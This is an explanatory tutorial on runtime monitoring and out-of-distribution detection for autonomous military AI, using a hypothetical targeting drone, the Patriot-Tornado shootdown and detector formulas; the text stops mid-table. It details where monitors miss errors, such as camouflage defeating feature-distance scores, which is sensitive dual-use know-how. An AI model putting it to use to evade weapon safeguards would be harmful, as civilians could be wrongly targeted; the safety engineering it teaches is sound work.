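# Detecting unpredictable behaviour in autonomous military AI systems: runtime monitoring and anomaly detection

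## Why autonomous military systems are watched after testing

Runtime monitoring means checking an autonomous machine, or an AI component inside it, while it operates. A monitor is software or hardware that runs alongside the system and raises an alert when the system's inputs, internal state or actions look wrong. Anomaly detection provides statistical methods for deciding how far a measurement must depart from normal to warrant an alert. In military use, the aim is to catch unpredictable behaviour. Definitions of this term compete, but here it means behaviour that designers, testers or operators did not anticipate from what they knew of the system and its conditions. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) treats monitoring as an addition to testing and formal verification (mathematical proof about what a program can do), not a replacement for either.

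### From camera image to action

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a small drone searches a road for military vehicles. Its camera stores an image as a grid of values, and preprocessing software resizes the grid and evens out the brightness. A neural network then draws a box around each vehicle and attaches a label, such as "truck" or "missile launcher", with a confidence between 0 and 1. The planning software might have a rule that if "missile launcher" stays above 0.80 for ten frames in a row, the drone turns to follow the vehicle and sends its position to the operator. The flight controller carries out the turn. On an armed drone, the same rule could start an engagement.

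An error early in this chain can pass through to the end. The planner receives a label and a number, neither of which indicates that a cloud covered half the picture.

The network learned to label vehicles from training data, for example 40,000 pictures in which people had already marked them. During training, an algorithm adjusted millions of internal values, called parameters, until the network's labels mostly matched the human ones. Nobody wrote down what a launcher looks like. If nearly all the pictures showed summer farmland at midday, taken at a slant from 200 metres up, the parameters suit those conditions, but how well they suit others is unknown.

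In winter, snow changes the background of every frame. This is an example of distribution shift, a change in the conditions that generate the inputs, so that they no longer match the training or test data. A single image can also be unlike the training data, such as one of a burnt-out launcher under a net, seen from straight above. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution, or OOD. Designers try to avoid these inputs by specifying an operating envelope, the conditions and limits within which they designed and tested the system. For this drone, the envelope might be an altitude of 100 to 300 metres, daylight and no heavy rain. But inputs can be unfamiliar even inside the envelope. A vehicle type that entered service last month can appear at noon, at 200 metres, in clear air, and checks of altitude and time will not detect anything unusual.

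Real aerial imagery has all of these problems. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) lists altitude, camera angle and lighting among the factors that change a vehicle's appearance. Infrared cameras help at night but don't solve these problems. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that conditions such as weather, viewpoint and sensor vary substantially both within and between infrared drone datasets.

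*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how viewpoint affects current models, using real drone pictures of vehicles. All 12 of the models it singled out scored lower, averaged over eight tasks, when the camera pointed straight down than when it tilted down by 30 degrees. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship and the strongest model tested, lost 11.76 points. The size of the drop can't be applied to a weapon, because these models are not targeting networks and some of the tasks, such as estimating where the picture was taken, have little to do with naming a vehicle. But the results do show that viewing angle still affects even a strong model.

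### What tests before fielding leave open

Suppose ten conditions, such as height, angle, light, season and haze, affect the drone's behaviour, and each can take five values. That makes 5^10 (about 9.8 million) combinations. Testing each combination once, at 1,000 flights a year, would take nearly ten thousand years.

Testers try a system in a sample of conditions and infer how it will behave in the rest. Wojton and Porter (2020), in *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, argued that this inference fails when the system is a black box, meaning that testers cannot inspect its internal decisions. Both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In their example, a ground vehicle has to stay on the road, and a tester varies the visual contrast of the road edge and plots how often the vehicle avoids it. If the vehicle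 is in fact reacting to a rise in the ground, the plot records a coincidence and will mislead anyone who relies on it where the edge is clearly visible but flat. Simulation can hide the same problem. A simulator may reproduce the sensor's physics correctly but never vary the angle of a gun barrel, which is what the system relies on to judge threats.

One proposed remedy for unpredictable behaviour starts well before a system is fielded. Developers obtain a model of what causes the system's decisions, then try to break that model with tests. This is easier when the system consists of separate modules and requires much more data when it is one large network. A programme that can do this leaves less for the runtime monitor to detect.

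The test location also matters. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning against that one setting can fit the system to it so closely that it performs worse in other terrain, even terrain included in its training data.

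Faults that look tolerable individually can also combine in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts the Royal Air Force inquiry, which blamed a combination of how Patriot classified targets, the firing rules, the batteries' autonomous operation, and technical and procedural failings. Testing the classifier alone would have covered only the first of these factors.

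Testing estimates a system's performance over the conditions that testers sampled, but an opponent looks for the conditions in which the system does worst and produces more of them. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate with no published count to support it. The same article cites Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, for Maven, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform. Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures may not describe the current software. The drop in adverse conditions matters because an enemy can often choose when to move.

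Finally, a system may change after it passes its tests. Most AI systems are static, so their parameters stay fixed at fielding and their behaviour changes only when someone installs an update. A continually learning system keeps adjusting its parameters from new data during operations. Ayeza Areej, in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, argues that certification becomes less and less meaningful for such a system, because it attests to performance under specified conditions at one point in time. The enemy can also tamper with what the system learns by controlling what it observes.

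Wojton and Porter argued that online learning is "really just online change" and that every change requires recertification. They proposed dividing this work among three levels. Front-line troops would run minimal checks on critical decisions, experts would recertify particular components, and depots would use formal testing to integrate what the fleet had learned. They also doubted that individual units could learn much in real time with the methods of 2020. To match the training hours of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game, the entire planned F-35A fleet would have to fly for 200 years.

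Builders today will more often work with a system that stays fixed between updates. The monitor still needs checking after each update, because new parameters change the network's internal values and a threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

The US Air Force took up these problems in a 2020 study by its Scientific Advisory Board, the body that Wojton and Porter were briefing. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board (2019), in the charter for *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, described adaptive systems with so many inputs and adjustments that they become "near infinite state systems", whose actual range of behaviour can be unknowable. It conceded that the ability to prevent unintended behaviour was limited. The study was to:

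- survey past failures in civilian and defence systems;
- sort unintended behaviours and cyber vulnerabilities into classes, and trace their origins to software design, operating environment or use;
- review theoretical methods for assessing logic errors in software with a near-infinite number of states;
- evaluate software designs that make such errors easier to detect;
- assess ways of detecting, alerting to and avoiding unintended behaviour "beyond simple run-time limiters";
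- recommend research, and judge whether the resulting improvements would survive an adversary's countermeasures.

A run-time limiter is a fixed bound on what the system may do, such as a maximum speed. The charter is good evidence that the Air Force considered such bounds insufficient, but it isn't evidence that anything better worked.

### The Air Force target-recognition test

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental target-recognition program, based on a 2021 account by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a second sensor, almost directly overhead, and had to find several missiles. Simpson said its accuracy on the new data was "maybe about 25 percent",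 while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

This is a spoken remark with no technical report behind it. Simpson gave no number of images and did not explain how the program computed its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. Later retellings also differ from his account. Air Force Times reported that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a switch of sensor data in a test. The case is still an example of a system failing under distribution shift with no sign of the failure in its own output.

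An alarm based on that output might be set to sound when confidence falls below 0.80. If every answer had a confidence of 0.90, the alarm would never sound, even though the program gets 75 out of 100 pictures wrong. The hypothetical drone's planner, which also has a cut-off of 0.80, would act on all 75 wrong answers.

The arithmetic of confidence explains how this can happen. Many networks compute a raw score z for each class they know and convert the scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

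p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tank" give "launcher" a share of 0.94. The shares always add up to 1 across the known classes. A picture of a tractor that produces the same three scores is also labelled "launcher" with a share of 0.94, because the formula only compares the known classes with one another and doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is.

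A larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and degraded with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. On clean pictures, the networks' confidence tracked whether their answers were correct. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15 and the networks stayed overconfident. Discarding the least confident tenth of the answers, which should remove errors first, helped less as the degradation grew and eventually did not help at all. A standard correction fitted on clean pictures made almost no difference. The paper concludes that a model's own confidence could not reveal the shift in the pictures, and suggests the network's internal activations as a more promising signal. The tests used simulated damage and a simple classifier on top of each network,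 and a fully retrained network might behave differently.

New varieties of a known object cause similar problems. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on subtypes absent from training fell by 29 to 40 points on three of four image collections, and by 7 to 13 on the fourth. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. For the drone, the equivalent would be a launcher on an unfamiliar chassis.

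### The monitor's working cycle

A monitor therefore needs a measurement of its own. For the drone, it could run through five steps on every frame:

1. **Observe.** Copy the image, the network's internal values, or the commands going to the flight controller.
2. **Score.** Reduce the copy to one number, s, that grows as the frame departs from normal.
3. **Compare.** Raise an alert if s exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set, which is a collection of normal examples held back from training.
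4. **Respond.** Withhold the label, ask the operator, hand control to a simpler program, or send the drone home.
5. **Record.** Store the frame, the score, the software version and the response.

The comparison step involves a trade-off between false alarms, which are alerts raised when nothing needs attention, and detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alert. Suppose the builder sets the threshold at the score that only ten of 10,000 normal frames exceed. At ten frames a second, the monitor will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring five high scores in a row removes many of them but adds about half a second of detection delay. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers ten metres in that half second. An alert that comes after the harm has happened counts as a miss, the same as no alert.

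How a monitor can respond to unexpected behaviour depends on whether an operator can be reached. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for a link to an operator. Without that link, a monitor cannot refer a problem to an operator and must respond on board.

Wojton and Porter wanted recording to be a formal requirement throughout a system's life, so that the causes of unintended behaviour could be diagnosed whenever they appeared. They also wanted the data secured from end to end, since an adversary can attack the recording system too.

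A monitor can measure a system's inputs, internal state or actions. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, similarly sorts existing methods by where they operate in the perception system and whether they need training.

Input monitoring works without access to the network, so the builder can develop it separately. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), it requires a clearly defined operating envelope and a network that is reliably correct inside it. A military drone may well meet neither condition. Internal-state monitoring reads the values inside the network as it processes a frame. Two networks trained on the same pictures can react differently to a new picture, and only measurements from the network in use can show how that network reacts. Internal monitoring requires access that a supplier may refuse,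 and the monitor is tied to one version of the software.

Checks on actions compare commands and movements with limits on speed, area or the use of a weapon. They can stop a dangerous manoeuvre without identifying its cause. But a drone that mistakes a tractor for a launcher may still turn smoothly and stay inside its permitted area, breaking no limit on movement. The monitor has to measure an earlier stage of the system's processing to catch that error before the planner acts on it.

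## Deciding what counts as unpredictable behaviour

Nobody can program a monitor to detect "unpredictable behaviour" without first deciding what to measure and whose predictions count. Suppose a drone leaves the road it was following and starts to circle a farm. The camera may have produced a picture unlike the training data. The network may have mistaken a tractor for a launcher. Or the drone may have correctly followed a planning rule that the operator didn't know about. Detecting each of these would require a different measurement.

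### Five kinds of event

Behaviour counts as unpredictable when it departs from some reference, such as a set of pictures, a written limit or a person's expectation. Before choosing a detection method, the builder has to name the reference and the people who would be surprised.

| Event | What the monitor compares | Who did not expect it | Example on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The current frame with the training data or calibration set | The designers who collected the data | Snow covers the road, and no training picture had snow |
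| Wrong model output | The network's label with what is really there | Designers and testers who relied on the network in these conditions | A tractor gets the label "missile launcher" |
| Action outside written limits | A command or position with a limit on speed, area, time or weapon use | The people who approved the system on the understanding that it would stay within the limit | The drone crosses the edge of its search area |
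| Action that surprises the operator | The drone's action with what the operator expected from training, the briefing and the display | The operator, though perhaps not the designer | The drone circles a farm, as its planning rule requires |
| Unexpected interaction between systems | The systems' joint behaviour with their behaviour in combined tests | The teams that tested each system separately | Two drones both follow one truck and leave the road unwatched |

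Only the checks for unfamiliar inputs and broken limits can run entirely on board, since the drone can carry a calibration set and a map of its search area. The other checks need outside information, such as the vehicle's true identity, what the operator expected or another machine's state.

A single mishap can include several of these events. For example, snow makes the input unfamiliar, the network mislabels it, and the resulting turn surprises the operator. If the monitor records only the turn, investigators will start with the planner, even though it worked correctly.

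A system can break a limit in a predictable way. For example, testers may know that a drone drifts 20 metres past its boundary in strong wind. The monitor should still report the drift, but as a known defect.

Operator surprise is hard to measure directly. A monitor can count how often operators cancel a manoeuvre, take manual control or ask for an explanation, but these counts also depend on training. A new operator may cancel a correct turn, while an experienced one who trusts the display too much may accept a wrong one. With some software, even the designer has no single expected action in mind. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) warns that generative AI can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism", meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. The monitor then has to compare the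 system's behaviour with a range of acceptable actions.

Interactions can cause problems even when every component passes its own checks. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warns that hidden interactions within or between systems can create feedback loops and other unintended effects, and that machine learning may make these more likely. Redundant components, added as safeguards, increase complexity and can weaken human oversight by encouraging operators to trust the machine too much. A monitor is also an added component, so the builder has to test it together with everything it connects to.

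### Novelty and harm

An unfamiliar situation may be harmless, and a familiar one may end in a wrongful attack. The drone could meet all four combinations on one road:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A supply truck drives along a dry summer road, and the network labels it "truck" | A tractor of a model common in the training pictures, in clear light, gets the label "missile launcher", and the drone attacks it |
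| **Unfamiliar** | Snow falls for the first time, and the network still labels the truck correctly | A bus stands under camouflage netting, which no training picture showed, and the drone attacks it as a launcher |

A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm for the snow and for the bus. If the operator had no action to take about the snow, that alarm would be false. The detector would miss the attack on the tractor, because nothing in the picture was new.

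The snow alarm might still be useful, because it would warn the unit that the system was tested in different conditions. That could justify closer supervision even while the labels stay correct. Whether the alarm counts as false depends on what the unit wanted the monitor for, and the builder should settle this before counting false alarms.

Harm also differs from model error. If the network confuses a truck with a tank, the mistake causes no harm when the drone is not permitted to attack either. But a correct "launcher" label can lead to an unlawful attack if civilians are sheltering beside the launcher, and even a monitor that caught every wrong label would not detect the problem.

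### Novelty or model error

Much of the research on runtime monitors tests them on novelty. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test, because a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions before they affect the rest of the system. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

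D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

For a picture x, f(x) is the network's label and Ω(x) is the true label. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm for exactly the pictures outside D_f, the set where f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect novelty monitor does so for exactly the pictures outside D_ID, the set of pictures from the same distribution as the training data. D_ID depends only on the data, whereas D_f also depends on the network, so retraining can change which pictures should trigger the error monitor.

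Part of their objection is that nobody has drawn a clear boundary around D_ID. When they brightened a set of small test photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The pictures become "out of distribution" at some point, but a person has to choose that point. At the 80.4% step, a strict novelty monitor would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

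They also tested how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual pictures. Three sets showed objects from classes the network had never learned, three had changes such as blur or extra brightness, and three contained adversarial attacks (small alterations meant to fool the network). With two network designs, this made 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which pictures were unusual, they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake about novelty.

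The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases with unknown classes, where novelty detection should do best. The errors it missed there were all on familiar pictures. It missed larger shares in the tests with altered and attacked pictures, where it also discarded many correct answers.

The 7% figure depends on how many unusual pictures the test contains. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar frames and wrong on every frame showing an unknown class. In a test with 10,000 frames of each kind, it makes 600 errors on familiar frames and 10,000 on unknown ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. On a patrol with 10,000 familiar frames and only 100 unknown ones, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A result from an evenly mixed benchmark can therefore greatly overstate the share of errors a detector would catch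 on a drone that rarely meets anything new.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting novel inputs than at detecting the network's errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of internal values that the network produces on normal pictures and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. It caught the largest share of errors, but the novelty test did not show this. A buyer who compared only novelty scores could choose a monitor that catches fewer errors.

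The reply is that calling a label wrong requires the right label, and nobody can supply that in time during a mission over a hostile road. Confirmation may come hours later or never. Errors labelled before fielding can't include any involving a vehicle that the enemy has kept hidden. A monitor can, however, immediately measure the distance between a new frame and a calibration set. Guérin and colleagues themselves assume that the builder has no examples of unsafe inputs when fitting the monitor. Their argument that errors are easy to count depends on having labelled datasets.

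The two positions conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Guérin and colleagues point out that novelty monitors and error monitors are built the same way from normal training data, but researchers grade them differently. A builder can therefore install a monitor that measures unfamiliarity and, before fielding it, judge it by the errors it catches in labelled tests. Because the monitor measures only unfamiliarity, its alerts in operation should read "unfamiliar input".

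Knowing which inputs a network gets wrong can also help the builder fit the monitor better. One of the networks in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Monitors usually learn from all the training pictures, including the misclassified ones, as examples of normal operation. Removing the misclassified pictures raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but the builder only has to filter data they already have.

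These experiments used networks that give each picture one label. A targeting network also has to find the vehicles in a wide scene, and it can fail by not drawing a box around one. A monitor that only accepts or rejects the network's predictions can't catch this failure, because there is no prediction to reject.

### Two accounts of predictability

A monitor that checks for wrong labels would not report a correct action that nobody expected. Whether such an action counts as unpredictable depends on what the word means, and two bodies of work on military and security AI define it differently.

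Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs predictability with understandability, so that AI should do what people expect and for intelligible reasons. Spazian and colleagues report from that study that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both vary with the environment and with how well the people involved understand the system. The same drone may be predictable to its designer over farmland but unpredictable to a new operator over a town, so a single predictability score for it would mean little.

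A later report, *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), examines the sources of unpredictable behaviour, concentrating on data. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used in development and testing, but such data are hard to collect in combat. Failures are therefore inevitable, though it is impossible to anticipate each one. UNIDIR's announcement of the report quoted Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are unique because "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

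"Unforeseeable" is too strong a word for whole types of failure. Spazian and colleagues list four common data problems: incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. A builder can look for signs of each, such as missing frames, blur, conflicting readings from two sensors, or a growing distance from the calibration set. The builder cannot foresee when such a problem will arise or what the system will then do.

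Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. Under their test, an outcome is predictable if people could have foreseen it when the system was deployed, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. They argue that even a system with no detectable errors in design or development may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. The drone that circles a farm because its rule requires it would be an example.

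The accounts can lead to different judgements of the same system. Suppose a drone always turns back when it meets smoke, and no engineer can explain why. Taddeo and colleagues could call it predictable, since everyone knows what it will do. But it would fail Holland Michel's companion requirement of understandability, which matters because without an explanation nobody can tell whether dust or fog would also make the drone turn back. The data account is easier to implement in a monitor because it refers to properties of the input. A formally correct but unwanted outcome may not be detectable from the input or the network, so the builder needs a separate statement of what the commander wanted.

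Taddeo and colleagues want governance to centre on the human-machine team, with shared standards for how such teams are composed. However, a 2016 UNIDIR paper on accidents, summarised in a list of UNIDIR's publications (UNIDIR, 2021), suggested that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. The two views are compatible if the team is tested, rather than assumed to prevent harm because a person is present.

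*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a narrower target, which is whether people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. By that standard, a drone is predictable if people can foresee that it will stay inside its area and attack only what it should, even if they can't foresee its exact path. This suits a monitor better than having to predict every movement, which would trigger alarms for many harmless turns.

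### Failure and unintended engagement in US policy

The directive that governs US autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines two terms that a programme might use to specify what its monitor should detect.

"Failure" means an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The listed causes include software errors, jamming, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

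A monitor can detect some of what this definition covers, such as a lost radio link, a falling frame rate or a motor that doesn't respond to commands. The definition also includes perceived degradation, so an operator's report can count even if engineers later find nothing wrong, and software can log that report. A monitor can measure performance "as designed" where the design includes numbers, but it can measure performance "as intended" only if someone wrote the intention down in a form that software can check. It can't directly measure whether a situation was unanticipated, so it has to rely on proxies such as unfamiliar inputs.

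"Unintended engagement" means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A drone can record when and where it released a weapon, and at which object, but it usually can't record what the object was or who stood behind it. Investigators may establish those facts later, so the definition is useful for classifying an incident afterwards, but a monitor that waited to confirm every element of it would always respond too late.

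The directive's design rules come closer to something a monitor can check during operation. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A clock and a position sensor can check both limits. Like other checks on actions, these would not catch the attack on the tractor.

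Failures and unintended engagements overlap only in part. A drone that refuses every valid target has failed without engaging anyone, while a system that performs as designed can still kill people nobody meant to target. The directive says that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets, so a monitor that prevented unintended engagements by blocking every attack would not comply.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

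The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in March 2003 is a test case for all of these definitions. The incident shows how a system can work as designed and still kill the wrong people. The battery's classification software applied written rules, so the case provides no evidence about neural networks.

According to the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight profile met the computer's criteria for such a missile, which were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply. It also lacked part of its communications equipment, which left the crew without the wider picture of the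 airspace. The crew believed they were under attack and fired.

A monitor for unfamiliar input would probably have raised no alarm, because coalition jets returned to base every day and the Tornado's track fell inside the programmed criteria. A monitor that compared the track with recorded flights of the missiles Iraq was likely to have might have found a difference, but the inquiry's account doesn't establish how large it would have been.

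**Wrong model output.** The event fits this definition even though the software had applied its rules correctly. In the notation of Guérin and colleagues, f(x) was "missile" and Ω(x) was "aircraft". But a monitor could have raised an alert only with separate evidence about the object, such as data from another radar or the flight plans of returning aircraft.

A monitor that checks for action outside written limits would have raised no alert, because the firing rules allowed the crew to defend themselves against a missile of this kind. It could have raised one if the battery's software had contained a rule against firing into a corridor reserved for returning aircraft.

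**Action that surprises the operator.** There was no alert before the launch. The crew acted on the missile shown on their display and were surprised only afterwards.

**Unexpected interaction between systems** describes the accident best, because broad criteria, a missing reply, an incomplete communications link and a normal descent combined to cause it. A monitor could have looked for that combination only if someone had specified it beforehand and had supplied the battery with data about friendly flights.

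Two of the five definitions cover the event, but neither would have produced a timely alert from the battery's own data. A timely alert would have required an independent reference.

The directive, which came two decades later, would class the shooting as an unintended engagement. Whether it was also a "failure" depends on how one reads "as intended or designed", because the classifier performed as designed but not as intended. The shooting fits easily into Taddeo and colleagues' category of formally correct but unwanted outcomes.

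### Writing a reportable event

Holland Michel's distinction between a class of events and its instances explains how a builder can write down unpredictable events in advance. The builder can foresee that a classification will at some point contradict the flight plan, but not which aircraft it will involve, when, or why.

An entry needs four parts:

1. **Observable signal.** Name a quantity that a sensor or log actually records. "The drone is confused" doesn't qualify, but "the label changed four times in ten frames" does.
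2. **Reference.** Name the data, limit, plan or second sensor for the comparison, with its version.
3. **Time window.** State how long the signal must last and the latest moment at which an alert is still useful. The directive's description of operator-supervised weapons supplies a deadline, because operators must be able to intervene before unacceptable levels of damage occur.
4. **Consequence.** State what could follow if nobody responds. This decides which events deserve an interruption and which can wait for the daily log.

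In one sentence: *if [signal] departs from [reference] for [duration], raise an alert before [deadline], because [consequence] could follow.*

The entries below use illustrative values. Real ones depend on the costs of false alarms and misses.

| Event | Observable signal | Reference | Time window | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Distance of the frame's internal values from normal | Calibration set for the installed software version | Five frames in a row; alert before the tenth, when the planner acts | The drone follows the wrong vehicle |
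| Wrong model output | The camera network reports "launcher" and the infrared network reports another class | Rate of agreement between the two in test flights | Three frames in a row; alert before any engagement | Attack on a civilian vehicle |
| Action outside limits | Position and velocity | Boundary of the approved search area | Alert three seconds before the predicted crossing | Use of force outside the area |
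| Operator surprise | The operator cancels a turn or takes control | Mission plan shown at launch | Within ten seconds of the turn; review before the next flight | On a later flight, the operator intervenes too late |
| Unexpected interaction | An air-defence battery classifies a track as a missile inside a return corridor | Current airspace plan | Alert at once, before launch | Loss of a friendly aircraft |

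An empty field in an entry shows the builder what is missing. If there is no reference, for example because no second sensor can check a label, the programme has to add a source of evidence or leave the event for investigators to identify after the mission. If the deadline falls before any operator could react, the response has to be automatic.

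## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares a score with a threshold, and several formulas can produce that score. They differ in the access they need and in which unfamiliar inputs they miss, so it helps to know first how inputs become unfamiliar.

### Why inputs become unfamiliar

In the University of York review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) sort the causes of unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and their true labels, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a truck looks different in snow but is still a truck. In a semantic shift, the labels change, for example because a new vehicle class appears.

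They list four causes of covariate shift:

- faults in the platform, such as a blurred camera, a worn mount that vibrates, or software that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit;
- weather beyond what the designers planned for;
- sampling bias, because some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to collect;
- use outside the intended domain, as when someone imports a car designed for US roads into the UK.

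Semantic shifts arise when developers leave a rare class out of the training data or when the system is used for a new task. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) also counts malicious inputs as out-of-distribution data.

The right response to an unfamiliar input depends on why it is unfamiliar. A blurred picture of a known truck and a sharp picture of an unknown vehicle may get the same anomaly score, but in the first case the lens needs cleaning, while in the second an analyst should examine the picture.

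The review also separates three ways a car's sign-reading network can fail. The sign may lie outside the car's operating envelope, such as a Chinese road sign seen by a car built for Europe. It may lie inside the envelope but hardly appear in the training data, such as a rare European sign. Or it may appear in the training data, but the network failed to learn it. A measure of distance from the training data can reveal the first two problems but will probably miss the third, because the input is familiar.

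Detection is useful well before a system is fielded. Hodge and colleagues describe uses at four stages:

1. During specification, engineers write a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".
2. During data management, they look for gaps and wrong labels in the training data.
3. During training and verification, they look for parts of the envelope where the network is weak.
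4. During operation, the detector checks live inputs.

Fixing a gap found at the second stage takes some extra photography, but by the fourth stage the drone is already over the road.

### From one frame to one score

Once the drone's software has resized a picture, scoring it takes three steps:

1. The network's layers convert the picture into a list of, say, 512 numbers, called the feature vector h.
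2. The final layer converts h into one raw score z_k for each known class k.
3. The detector computes its own score s from the raw scores, the feature vector or the picture.

The detectors below differ only in step 3. In each formula, a higher s means a less familiar picture.

**Maximum softmax probability** uses the largest of the softmax shares p_k:

s = 1 − max_k p_k

This detector relies on a network's tendency to favour one class clearly on familiar pictures and to spread its shares across several classes on unfamiliar ones. A picture whose largest share is 0.94 gets s = 0.06. The detector fails whenever the network is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's target-recognition program was.

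**The energy score** uses the size of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

s = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a tractor gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, and a real launcher gets 10, 7 and 6. Softmax gives both a largest share of 0.94, but the energy score is −4.07 for the tractor and −10.07 for the launcher, so the tractor counts as less familiar. The formula relies on familiar objects producing larger raw scores. A lorry carrying a long pipe may also produce large scores if it strongly activates the features the network associates with a launcher.

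**Mahalanobis distance** works on the feature vector. Before fielding, the builder computes the average feature vector μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation:

s = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, a frame 4 units from the "truck" average along the first feature scores 4²/1² = 16. A frame 4 units away along the second scores 4²/4² = 1, because trucks often vary that much in that feature.

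The formula treats each class as a single cloud of points. If trucks seen from the side form one cloud and trucks seen from above form another, their average falls in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar object that lands there gets a low score. The builder also needs enough pictures to estimate C, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. The builder stores the feature vectors of the training pictures, and the detector measures the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest of them:

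s = ‖h − h_(k)‖

With k = 1, a single stray training picture can make a strange object look familiar, but raising k to 10 may trigger an alarm every time the system sees a legitimate vehicle that appears in only five training pictures.

Both distances depend on what the network's features capture. Hodge and colleagues warn of a "feature gap", in which two objects differ in meaning but share a texture or shape. If the network gives a bus under camouflage netting the same features as a launcher, no distance between feature vectors will separate them.

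An ensemble is a set of several trained networks, and it scores a picture by how much their outputs differ. It fails when the networks have learned the same mistake from the same data. A reconstruction detector uses a second network, called an autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild normal pictures. The score is the rebuilding error. This detector can miss a new object that the autoencoder happens to rebuild well, and it is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution.

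Every method needs a calibration set. The other requirements differ:

| Score | Access to the network | Extra data | Computing per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class shares | None | Negligible |
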